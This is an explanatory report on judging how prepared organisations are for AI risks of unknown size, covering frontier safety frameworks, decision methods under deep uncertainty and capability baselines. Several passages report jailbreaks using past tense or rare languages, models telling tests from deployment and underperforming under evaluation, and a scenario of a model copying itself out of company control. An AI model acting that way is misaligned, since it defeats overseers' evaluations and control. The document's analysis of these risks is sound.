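# Assessing how prepared organisations are for AI risks of unknown size

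## What preparedness means when the size of a hazard is unknown

Preparedness is an organisation's demonstrated ability to foresee, prevent, detect, withstand and recover from a hazard. People who assess it have mostly dealt with hazards that have occurred many times before. A city planning for floods has river records, and a hospital planning for winter influenza has decades of admissions data. Assessors have much less evidence about artificial intelligence (AI). A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, and nobody, including those companies, can say with confidence how likely the next model is to cause serious harm or how large that harm would be. Boards, customers and governments still have to judge whether an organisation is ready.

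*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by over 100 experts, calls the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave society open to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. An assessor of a single company or hospital faces the same choice on a smaller scale.

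### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as an AI model able to find and exploit software flaws. How much harm it could cause also depends on exposure and vulnerability. *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations reference on PreventionWeb, defines exposure as the presence of people, buildings and other assets in places a hazard can reach, and vulnerability as the characteristics that make them more susceptible to damage. In a drought example from Climate-ADAPT, the European Union's climate adaptation site, the hazard is the frequency and intensity of dry spells, the exposure is the farmland, and the vulnerability depends on how well the crops resist drought and whether the farmer can irrigate.

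The same division applies to the model that exploits software. A hospital's exposure is the set of its systems that an attacker can reach. Its vulnerability includes the weeks it takes to install security updates and the state of its backups. The hospital has no influence over how capable the next model will be, but it doesn't need to know that to disconnect old machines and rehearse a recovery. An organisation can therefore make some preparations, and others can inspect them, even though nobody has measured the hazard.

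Risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. PreventionWeb defines disaster risk in roughly this way, as the likelihood of loss over a given period. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC (2021), defines risk more loosely as "the potential for adverse consequences", which requires no stated probability. Assessors of AI often have to start with the looser definition because they can describe a harm and the steps that would lead to it well before they can defend a figure for its likelihood.

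Standard definitions of preparedness assume more knowledge of the hazard than an AI developer has. *Preparedness* (2017), a glossary entry from the UN office for disaster risk reduction (UNDRR), describes the capacity to anticipate, respond to and recover from "likely, imminent or current disasters", and bases that capacity on a sound analysis of the risks. An AI developer cannot offer such an analysis for a model it has not yet trained. The definition at the start of this section therefore does not require the disaster to be likely. It also adds prevention, because a developer can change the hazard itself, and the word "demonstrated", because a written plan shows only what an organisation intends.

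### Preparedness for harm and readiness to adopt AI

Many published indices of "AI readiness" or "AI preparedness" measure how well placed a country or company is to use AI, rather than how prepared it is for AI's risks. The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* covers 174 countries and averages scores for digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and legal frameworks. Its indicators include broadband subscriptions, science graduates, tariff rates and postal reliability, and the IMF says the index focuses on preparedness for adoption. The IMF rescales each country's value x on an indicator to (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest), where lowest and highest are the extremes among the countries in the sample. A country's score therefore shows its position relative to other countries, and would stay the same if the dangers of AI doubled.

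The Government AI Readiness Index, compiled by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy Oxford Insights, uses 69 indicators to rate how far 195 governments can harness AI to benefit the public. Preparing for new risks to national safety and security falls under resilience, one of its six headings. For companies, Cisco's *AI Readiness Index Methodology* sets out 49 indicators, each worth 100% for full deployment, 25–50% for partial deployment and nothing for none. A company that scores 86 or more is rated "Fully Prepared".

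AI readiness indices partly overlap with preparedness for harm. The IMF counts secure internet servers and the reach of social protection, and both would help in a crisis. But a company that has moved its customer service, software development and payments onto AI systems will tend to do well on an adoption index, and it also has more to lose when one of those systems fails. A high readiness score therefore does not show that an organisation can withstand harm.

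### Stationarity and the flood wall

Planners usually size a defence using records of past events. This relies on stationarity, the assumption that past frequencies and sizes of events are a fair guide to future ones. *Stationarity is dead* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2008) describes it for rivers as the idea that natural systems fluctuate "within an unchanging envelope of variability". Under this assumption, a quantity such as the year's highest flood has a fixed probability distribution, which engineers can estimate from measurements.

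Suppose engineers build a wall to the level that a river exceeds in 1% of years. If yearly flood peaks follow a normal distribution, that level is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If the mean then rises by half a standard deviation, the top of the wall is only 1.83 standard deviations above it, and the river exceeds the wall in about 3.4% of years. If the mean instead rises by a whole standard deviation, the gap shrinks to 1.33 and the river exceeds the wall in about 9% of years.

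| Rise in the mean (standard deviations) | Margin left above the new mean | Years in which the river tops the wall | Chance that it does so at least once in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 1% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 1.83 | 3.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 1.33 | 9% | 95% |

Real flood peaks do not follow a normal distribution exactly, and the last column treats each year as independent of the others. Even without these simplifications, a modest rise in the average would make the extreme floods that the wall is meant to stop much more frequent.

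The shift also takes years to detect in the record. The average of n years of measurements has a standard error of one standard deviation divided by the square root of n, so a rise of half a standard deviation takes about 16 years of new data to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a change seriously. Counting floods over the wall takes even longer, because the engineers should expect only about one every 30 years at the new rate.

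Water planners knew that the climate was changing. According to Milly and colleagues, they kept the old assumption of stationarity because they found climate projections vague and lacking in credibility, while the world went on spending over half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure. Milly and colleagues argued that stationarity should no longer be the default. The planners' doubts about projections were reasonable, but they did not make stationarity a sound assumption. Milly and colleagues still wanted planners to use the observational record. *21st century water management*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, reports their view that models should synthesise observations and can never replace them. In 2008 they were still calling for a successor to stationarity. Part of the answer has come from methods for deep uncertainty, the state in which experts cannot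 agree on the probabilities, the causal model or the value of the outcomes.

### Why AI hazards are harder still

AI capability changes between one assessment and the next, whereas a river's average changes over decades. Bengio and colleagues write that the best systems improve significantly from month to month. They estimate that, in about a year, the length of programming tasks AI agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes of a human programmer's time to about half an hour. Some of the change happens after training, when developers refine a model or let it use more computing power on each answer, so a test result can go out of date even for a model the assessor has already examined. The direction of change is clearer than its speed. For the years to 2030, Bengio and colleagues consider a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible.

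Unlike floods, people who want to misuse a model look for the weakest point in its defences. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense, and others who used a language that was rare in the training data. A safeguard's measured failure rate therefore applies only to the attacks the tester tried, and the actual rate can rise as soon as someone publishes a better attack. Burglary and terrorism present the same difficulty, but AI is unusual in that the attackers' tools may be improving at the same time as the model being protected.

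Finally, there are too few severe events to estimate how often they occur. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, contrast AI with older high-risk industries, whose safety practices grew out of accidents. Some possible AI harms, such as a biological weapon made with a model's help, could be irreversible or global, which would leave little chance to learn from the first case. A record without catastrophes is only weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a catastrophe were 53% a year, four years would still pass without one about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Four such years therefore rule out only yearly risks above about 53% at the usual 95% confidence level, and even that bound assumes stationarity, meaning that the risk stayed constant.

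This last difficulty does not apply to AI hazards such as fraud and fake intimate images, which are common enough to count. But systematic data on how often they occur and how severe they are remain limited.

### What a model can do, what it tends to do and what safeguards allow

When a developer calls a model safe, an assessor needs to know whether the claim is about the model's capability, its propensity or its safeguards. For the model that can exploit software flaws, capability is what it can do when testers remove its restrictions and try to get its best performance. Propensity is how it tends to behave, for example whether it attacks a system that nobody asked it to touch. Safeguards determine how much of this affects the outside world. They include filters that refuse criminal requests, monitoring that catches users who get past the filters, and security that stops thieves from copying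 the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned).

Stelling and colleagues describe the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. For frontier AI, they describe three usual forms, any of which a developer can use. An inability argument is that the model lacks the dangerous capability. A control argument is that the safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the capability. An alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

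The argument from inability stops holding when a stronger model arrives or someone finds a better way to use the present one. Control weakens as attackers learn, and much of it disappears if the developer publishes the weights, because users can then modify the model on their own machines. The argument from alignment depends on models behaving in use as they do in tests, and the evidence on this is discouraging. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real deployment, and that in some experiments models performed below their ability under evaluation. They also describe a study in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable models.

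### Frontier safety frameworks

AI companies' main answer to a hazard they cannot forecast is the frontier safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September, calling it a Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frameworks: Anthropic,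 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

Most of these frameworks use "if-then" commitments. For instance, if tests show that a model can give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, the company will tighten security and monitoring. The company does not have to predict when this will happen or how likely it is, and it can act while the evidence is still ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues note that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

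The method can fail if the company doesn't notice that the condition holds, or if it doesn't keep its word. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its policy the commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain the company's reasoning that a developer that stops alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. They find the argument largely persuasive, and they point out that the old policy already contained an escape clause and that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The change gives assessors a reason to treat a framework as evidence of what a company intends, and to look elsewhere for evidence of what it is able to do.

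### Who assesses whom

Developers are the first to assess their own preparedness, and they know the most because they have the training records, the internal test results and, often, models more capable than any they have released. They also have the strongest interest in a favourable answer. Williams and Freund observe that under its February 2026 policy, Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact from its risk reports, the periodic documents in which it argues how much risk its models pose. The policy requires independent review of those reports only in narrow circumstances.

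Outside reviewers know less about a company but are more independent of it. Some work inside the company with access to its models. Others rely on what companies publish, as Stelling and colleagues did when they compared the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. This allows a like-for-like comparison, but they acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do.

Regulators have begun to give the frameworks legal weight. In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires it to send its framework to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to publish theirs and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework.

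Supervisors of exposed firms, such as a banking authority or a health regulator, have a different task, because the firms they examine did not build the models that threaten them. A bank cannot easily test the capabilities of an attacker's model, so its supervisor has to concentrate on exposure, vulnerability and speed of recovery. Examining firms one at a time can also miss dependencies they share. A small number of models now underpin applications in finance, healthcare and education, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and a fault in one can spread to every service that depends on it. A supervisor could find each bank well prepared to lose its AI provider and overlook that all of them use the same one.

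## Choosing a planning method without reliable probabilities

An organisation cannot prepare equally for everything, so an assessor should find out how it decided what to prepare for and how much to spend. The standard method is to list the possible hazards, give each a probability and choose the plan with the lowest expected loss, which is the sum of each hazard's loss multiplied by its probability. Motor insurers can work this way because they can estimate the probabilities from millions of past claims. Competent forecasters can give very different probabilities for frontier AI hazards, and the best plan may depend on which forecaster the organisation believes.

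Planners in defence, water management and climate policy have developed methods for working without reliable probabilities. They start with a candidate plan and look for the conditions under which it would fail. Then they decide whether to accept the risk of those conditions, guard against them or watch for signs of them.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company faces AI-assisted attacks on its computer systems. It can keep its current safeguards, install full safeguards now, or prepare in stages by improving its monitoring now and designing stronger isolation that it will build only if the attacks get worse. The table gives its total loss in millions of euros, including the cost of the safeguards and the damage from attacks.

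| Plan | Small hazard | Medium hazard | Large hazard | Worst loss | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep current safeguards | 0 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Staged preparation | 5 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Full safeguards now | 25 | 25 | 30 | 30 | 25 |

Regret is a plan's loss minus the loss of the best plan for the same hazard. If the hazard turns out to be large, the best plan is full safeguards, with a loss of 30. Keeping the current safeguards then has a regret of 70, and staged preparation has a regret of 10. A company that follows the minimax regret rule chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is staged preparation. A more cautious company might compare only the plans' worst losses, a rule named after the statistician Abraham Wald, and install full safeguards now.

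Neither rule uses probabilities. Expected loss does, and two forecasts lead to different choices.

| Forecast (small, medium, large) | Keep current safeguards | Staged preparation | Full safeguards now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 8%, 2% | 3.6 | 6.1 | 25.1 |
| 60%, 25%, 15% | 20 | 11.5 | 25.75 |

For example, the first figure is 0.9 × 0 + 0.08 × 20 + 0.02 × 100 = 3.6. The company should keep its current safeguards under the lower-risk forecast and prepare in stages under the higher-risk one.

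The company can compare its options without settling which forecast is right. If the medium hazard's probability stays at 8%, staged preparation becomes the better choice once the large hazard's probability passes about 6%. Forecasters who cannot agree on a figure may still agree on whether it is above 6%. Full safeguards have the lowest expected loss only if the large hazard's probability is at least 60%.

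A weakness of minimax regret is that the result depends on which hazards the company lists. Suppose someone adds a catastrophic hazard, under which the three plans lose 300, 120 and 60. The maximum regret of staged preparation rises to 60 while that of full safeguards stays at 25, so the rule now selects full safeguards, even though nobody has said how likely the catastrophe is. An assessor of such a plan should therefore check who drew up the list and why they left other hazards out.

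### Robust decision making

Robust decision making (RDM) extends this kind of comparison to thousands of possible futures. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed it (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012, *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*). It grew out of an argument at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, over computer simulations of combat. In 1982, during the two months a British task force spent sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the simulations' supporters to predict the war. The supporters declined, saying that the models offered insight rather than predictions. RDM still uses models, but to find where a plan would fail.

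Analysts and decision-makers work through five steps and usually repeat them:

1. They write down the goals, the available actions, the uncertain factors and a model that connects them.
2. They run each candidate plan through the model under hundreds or thousands of plausible futures, without first ranking the futures by likelihood.
3. They search the results statistically for the few conditions that best separate the futures in which a plan succeeds from those in which it fails.
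4. They show the decision-makers how the plans compare, including how likely the bad conditions would have to be before another plan looked better. The 6% in the example above is a figure of this kind.
5. They revise the plans, often by adding things to monitor and actions to take later, and test them again.

An early RAND study used the method to compare four climate policies: no action, a carbon tax, subsidies for low-carbon technology, and the tax and subsidies combined. The model had 30 uncertain inputs. The researchers generated 1,611 futures that all reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000. Emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten across these futures, but the combined policy was robust. The researchers could therefore compare the policies even though fifty years of data left future emissions highly uncertain.

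A robust plan performs well, compared with the alternatives, over a wide range of futures, but analysts have to choose how to measure this. One common measure is the number of futures in which a plan's regret stays below a limit. If the company sets the limit at 10, staged preparation passes for all three original hazards. When the catastrophe is added, it still passes for three out of four, and each of the other plans passes for two. Counting futures therefore favours staged preparation, whereas minimax regret favours full safeguards. But counting gives the catastrophe the same weight as any other future, which may be a poor way to treat a harm that the company could not survive. An organisation should explain its choice of measure before it sees the results, since it can otherwise pick whichever one supports the plan it wanted.

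The method also needs a model that can calculate outcomes. Hydrologists have good models of rivers, but nobody has a comparable model of how a rise in AI capability turns into attacks, failures and losses, and experts disagree about the mechanisms as well as the numbers. Thousands of runs of a poor model can give a false impression of thoroughness. For AI, the main benefit may come from steps that need little computing, such as writing down the assumptions a plan depends on and asking which could fail. Banks apply a similar idea in reverse stress tests, which start with the bank's failure and work back to what could cause it.

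### Adaptive pathways

RDM helps planners compare plans but gives less guidance on the order in which to act. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) focuses on that order. Planners first define success in a way they can measure. They then estimate, under many scenarios, when the present policy and each possible new action would stop meeting that definition. This moment is the adaptation tipping point, and its date, which varies by scenario, is the action's sell-by date. The date only has to be roughly right, for example "within 40 to 60 years".

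Next the planners link the actions into pathways, so that another action takes over whenever one reaches its tipping point. They draw the pathways as a map like a metro plan, with actions as lines and tipping points as the stations where travellers must change. They choose a few preferred pathways and decide which actions to take now, which to postpone, and what else to do now to keep later options open. Finally, they choose which quantities to monitor, called signposts, and set the values at which they must act, called triggers. Each trigger must leave enough time to put the next action in place before the tipping point.

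Haasnoot and colleagues tried this on the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water and protects the surrounding land. They defined success as a century with no floods and with water shortages no more often than once in ten years. In their scenarios, the sea rose by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100 and the Dutch population changed from 16 million to either 12 million or 24 million. They estimated that the existing policy would last about 30 years, and that improvements to the existing system could add about ten more.

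The exercise also showed that one decision could rule out other options. The Dutch could let the lake rise with the sea, so that surplus water still drained by gravity, and raise the dikes to match. Or they could keep the lake at its present level and install very large pumps. Either approach would prevent floods, but a higher lake also stores more fresh water for dry summers, and relying on pumps would rule out the water-supply measures that need a higher level. Planners who considered only flooding might not have noticed this until the pumps were installed.

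Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that the case was an illustration with many simplifying assumptions. They also quote the point, awkward for the whole field, that nobody can prove a planning method works by watching one plan unfold unless a rival plan runs in parallel.

### The Thames Estuary plan

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, has used adaptive pathways to plan tidal defences for London and the Thames Estuary. These defences protect 1.42 million people and property worth over £321 billion, according to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). The agency launched its plan in 2012, with provisional deadlines for raising the river walls and replacing the Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates that close against high tides. It promised to review these deadlines as evidence came in.

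The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over the last decade* (2021) describes the first full review, published in 2021, which covered ten indicators, including sea level, river flows and the number of people and properties on the floodplain. The university reported that the sea rose by an average of 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, compared with 1.43 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018.

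The Environment Agency then brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's long-term replacement from 2050 to 2040, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. It kept all the replacement options open until 2040. It did not change the 2040 deadline for raising defences downstream or the 2070 date for replacing the barrier.

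Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) explains that the sea was rising at about the rate the original plan had anticipated, so the hazard itself gave no reason to replace the barrier sooner. But operators were closing the barrier more often, which suggested that the walls upstream needed to be higher. Higher walls let operators leave the barrier open on moderate tides. The planners noticed the problem because they were monitoring the strain on the barrier as well as the size of the hazard. A company that runs an AI model could do the same by tracking how often its misuse filters activate and how far its human reviewers are falling behind.

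The plan has so far worked as intended. It prompted a change of course 27 years before the new deadline, without requiring agreement on a single forecast of sea level for 2100. But it is not yet clear whether the city will finish the work on time. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 Adaptation Pathway Project* reports that the upgrades are now expected to take significantly longer than planners previously thought. An estuary is also an easy case for this method, because the sea rises by millimetres a year and does not adapt to the walls. Human attackers can adapt to a safeguard, which can then reach its tipping point between two reviews.

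### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory to measure how wrong an estimate can be before a plan based on it becomes unacceptable. Technion's *What is Info-Gap Theory?* sets out its three elements: a description of the uncertainty, a model of how each plan performs, and a minimum standard that the plan must meet. The uncertainty takes the form of a family of ranges around the best estimate, each wider than the last. The analyst widens the range until the worst outcome within it breaks the standard. The widest range that still meets the standard is the plan's robustness, which in symbols is

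robustness of plan d = the largest α for which loss(d, u) ≤ L for every u within α of the estimate

where u is the uncertain quantity and L is the greatest loss the organisation will accept.

The invented company could apply this to the probability p of the large hazard. It estimates p at 2%, holds the medium hazard at 8% and gives the remaining probability to the small one. Keeping the current safeguards then has an expected loss of 1.6 + 100p, and staged preparation one of 5.4 + 35p. If the company will accept an expected loss of up to 15, the current safeguards remain acceptable until p reaches about 13%, which is 11 percentage points above the estimate. Staged preparation remains acceptable until p reaches about 27%, or 25 points above it. Full safeguards already exceed the limit at the 2% estimate, with an expected loss of 25.1. But if the company sets the limit at 5, only the current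 safeguards meet it at that estimate. An assessor therefore needs to see how the organisation chose its limit as well as the robustness score.

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has criticised the theory since 2006. In *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012), he argues that it measures robustness only near the estimate, which makes it unsuitable when the estimate is poor and the range of possibilities is vast. In *Review 2-2022* (2022), he adds that the theory's search stops at the first failure, wherever that occurs, and that the theory is a version of Wald's worst-case rule under another name.

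This matters when a plan fails only against medium attacks. Suppose an alarm always detects large attacks but misses medium ones, which then do unacceptable damage, while small attacks do little harm in any case. If the company's estimate is a small attack, the info-gap search widens until it reaches the medium attacks, then stops and gives the plan a low score, although the plan copes with everything larger. A rival plan that copes with small and medium attacks but fails under every large one gets a higher score.

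In Ben-Haim's account of the theory, the family of ranges has no upper limit, so the analyst excludes no possibility in advance. This answers the objection that the search covers only a fixed area, but the search still starts at the estimate and stops at the first failure. Ben-Haim (2012) also argues that robust choices are sometimes good bets in the ordinary probabilistic sense. This holds when the truth is more likely to lie near the estimate than far from it. Sniedovich replies that under deep uncertainty nobody has grounds to believe the truth is likely to lie near the estimate, since the estimate may be a wild guess. Sniedovich has the better argument here. Info-gap is useful when an organisation has an estimate that deserves some trust, such as a measured rate of successful phishing attacks, and wants to know how much error it can tolerate. It offers little protection when the estimate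 is a guess about a model that does not yet exist.

### Proposals to use these methods for AI

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes robust decision making as an alternative to policies that rely on contested forecasts. Mengesha credits the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear internal triggers. But each company sets its triggers separately for each kind of hazard, and the policies include little planning for what happens if prevention fails. They also lack triggers for harms that cross from one field to another, signposts outside the company, and an agreed sequence of responses. In one of Mengesha's examples, a model copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself further, and it isn't clear which company's trigger would apply or who would act.

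Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would maintain a library of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file response plans in advance. Each plan would state what observation would trigger a response, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans for gaps and conflicts. To discourage empty promises, organisations could post bonds, forfeited if they failed to act on their own triggers.

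The argument for sharing plans draws partly on laboratory games about climate change, in which players contribute money to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold. When players do not know where the threshold lies, cooperation collapses, even among people who would prefer to cooperate. Knowing what others intend to do could reduce that problem. But Mengesha admits that organisations might file impressive plans that they have neither the capacity nor the intention to carry out, and that the authority might wrongly take a full registry as evidence that the industry is prepared. The paper also uses the reasoning behind RDM without carrying out an RDM analysis, which would test plans across many futures.

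Other proposals use different parts of the toolkit. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, borrow from environmental management the idea that rules should change as evidence arrives. They acknowledge that changing rules can create uncertainty for companies and opportunities for industry to capture the regulator. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, suggests that governments simulate the effects of AI rules before adopting them, including how companies would adapt to avoid them. The proposal comes closest to RDM's use of models for exploration.

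Researchers disagree about how exact the triggers should be. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, examined four prominent governance frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union. They found that all four could change but none specified what information would prompt a change. They do not think this is necessarily a defect, because detailed rules cannot anticipate every contingency. Mengesha, by contrast, wants organisations to commit to specific responses in advance. A vague rule can cover a surprise, but an outsider cannot tell when an organisation has broken it. That gives assessors a strong reason to want at least some exact triggers, along with a general duty to respond to anything those triggers miss.

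No frontier developer appears to have published a robust decision making, adaptive pathways or info-gap analysis of its safety policy. The developers' if-then commitments usefully resemble the triggers in an adaptive plan, but they lack important parts of the method. A pathway for biological misuse, for example, would start with misuse filters and define when they stop being adequate, perhaps when testers can get round them in a day. It would then name the next action, such as restricting some answers to verified researchers, and the action to follow if that failed too. Each action would have an estimated sell-by date under slow and fast AI progress. Mengesha describes the developers' commitments to halt as firm, but Anthropic had withdrawn its own a month before the paper appeared, and a trigger is of little use if the organisation can drop the action attached to it.

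### The case for expected value

Many economists would object that probabilities are unavoidable. A company that chooses staged preparation over its current safeguards is acting as if the large hazard were likely enough to justify the cost. If the medium hazard has a probability of 8%, the large hazard's implied probability is above about 6%. Others can challenge that figure if the company states it, whereas a rule such as minimax regret can leave it unstated. Expected loss also gives a common scale for comparing hazards when there is not enough money to prepare for them all. Rare disasters can still count heavily, because a small probability multiplied by an enormous loss can be large. Mengesha, who wants more attention to recovery, accepts that prevention dominates such calculations where human extinction is at stake.

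A 2% estimate from a decade of insurance claims deserves much more confidence than a 2% estimate from a show of hands, but both enter a calculation as the same number. Heal and Millner (2015) make this argument for climate policy, and suggest methods that keep such estimates separate instead of merging them into one summary distribution.

The company can do this with its two forecasts. Under the calm forecast, keeping the current safeguards is best, and staged preparation has an expected loss 2.5 higher. Under the worried forecast, staged preparation is best, and keeping the current safeguards has an expected loss 8.5 higher. The company still uses probabilities but does not have to settle on one set of them. It can use ordinary expected loss for hazards such as fraud, where it has enough past cases to estimate probabilities, and test its plans against several forecasts for hazards that have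 not yet occurred.

### The case for precaution

Supporters of precaution answer the evidence dilemma by acting early. Kolt and colleagues argue that a measure can stop working if it is delayed. Closing borders, for example, can contain an epidemic while there are few cases and little information, but by the time the information is good, the disease may have spread too far to contain. The case for strong action can therefore weaken as evidence accumulates. The argument is strongest when the harm would be irreversible, as with the theft of model weights, because a company cannot recall them.

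Precaution also has drawbacks. Full safeguards cost the invented company at least 25 whatever happens, and money spent on the wrong hazard can't be spent on the right one. Mengesha notes that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, which leaves an organisation less ready for the real event. An early measure may also move a harm elsewhere. Paz argues that strict rules for one kind of AI system can push risky uses towards systems that regulators watch less closely.

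These objections are strongest against precautions that are expensive and hard to reverse. They are much weaker against cheap measures that shorten a later response, such as signing a contract with an incident response firm or designing a stronger isolation system before it is needed. Staged preparation in the example is one of these cheap measures, but its loss of 40 under the large hazard assumes that the company sees the attacks getting worse and builds the isolation in time. If the company misses the signal, it loses 5 on the preparation and still suffers the full loss of 100. Its regret is then 75, which is worse than if it had never prepared.

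## Setting the baseline for AI capability and harm

Staged preparation works only if the company notices the hazard growing, which requires a baseline, or reference state, to compare against. Assessors need a baseline to measure a capability, a rate of progress or an added harm, and choosing a different one can reverse their conclusion about a model.

Suppose a novice's chance of completing a dangerous project is 1% with the tools of 2021, 5% with the AI models already on the market and 6% with a newly trained model. The new model makes success six times as likely as it was with the 2021 tools, but adds one percentage point to the chance with models already on the market. Both figures are correct, so a developer that chooses its baseline after seeing the results can make the added risk look large or small.

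Developers and evaluators mostly use five kinds of baseline.

| Baseline | What it measures | What an assessor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed year | Total change since a known date | Other changes since then, such as better defences |
| A world without AI | Everything AI has added | How much AI the comparison group is using anyway |
| The previous model | What the latest release added | Many small steps that add up to a large one |
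| Human experts | Whether AI can replace scarce skill | Who the experts were and how they worked |
| Other available models | What one more release changes | The total risk from all the models together |

### Fixed years and previous models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses 2021 as a fixed baseline for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Novices are people with a basic relevant technical background. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so this baseline is close to a world without capable chatbots.

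Anthropic uses a later baseline than OpenAI for one of its weapons thresholds. The threshold appears in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, and covers novel chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic therefore treats help those models could give as part of the baseline, whereas OpenAI would count it as a contribution from AI.

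The two-year difference probably matters little for novel weapons, because the models of 2023 were far from replacing a leading specialist. It would matter a great deal if a company moved the reference year forward at each revision, because the baseline would then include more of AI's contribution each time. An assessor should record the reference year and check whether it has changed.

Comparing against a fixed year, such as 2021, keeps slow increases visible, but nobody can recreate that year's conditions. A novice recruited today has probably used chatbots for years, and laboratory suppliers may screen their customers more carefully than they did in 2021. A model can therefore give far more help than the tools of 2021 without raising the risk by the same factor.

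Comparing a model with its predecessor is much easier, because the developer already has the old scores. Anthropic uses this kind of comparison to decide when it must publish a risk analysis outside its usual cycle of three to six months. It must do so when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed.

If each of ten releases is 15% better than the last, no single step may look significant, but the tenth model is about four times as good as the starting point (1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4.05). Anthropic's wording limits this risk of drift because the comparison is with the last models it analysed, not simply the last one it released. But the company still decides what "significantly" means. Its October 2024 policy had a rule that outsiders could check more easily, requiring a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing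 power combined with the efficiency of training methods) or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements.

### Human experts

The evaluation organisation METR measures AI agents by their "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of a human programmer's work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The unit is easy to grasp, but METR's uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test.

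A time horizon also depends on which humans were timed. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. If those programmers took twice as long as people who knew the code well, a 12-hour horizon would shrink to 6 hours. Witkin also points out that METR's tasks need automatic scoring and involve no work with other agents, so they differ from most real jobs. The sampling objection affects the absolute figures more than the trend, since an error that scales every model's horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged.

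The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR also tried to compare the costs of AI and human work, using a public contest in which volunteers train a small language model as fast as they can. METR interviewed two leading contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each record. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then calculated the budget below which an AI agent was better value than a human, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 across the six models it tested.

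The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Counting only the cost of the successful ideas would have made human research look much cheaper than it is, and the AI agents worse by comparison. METR stresses that the $2,500 figure is very uncertain.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

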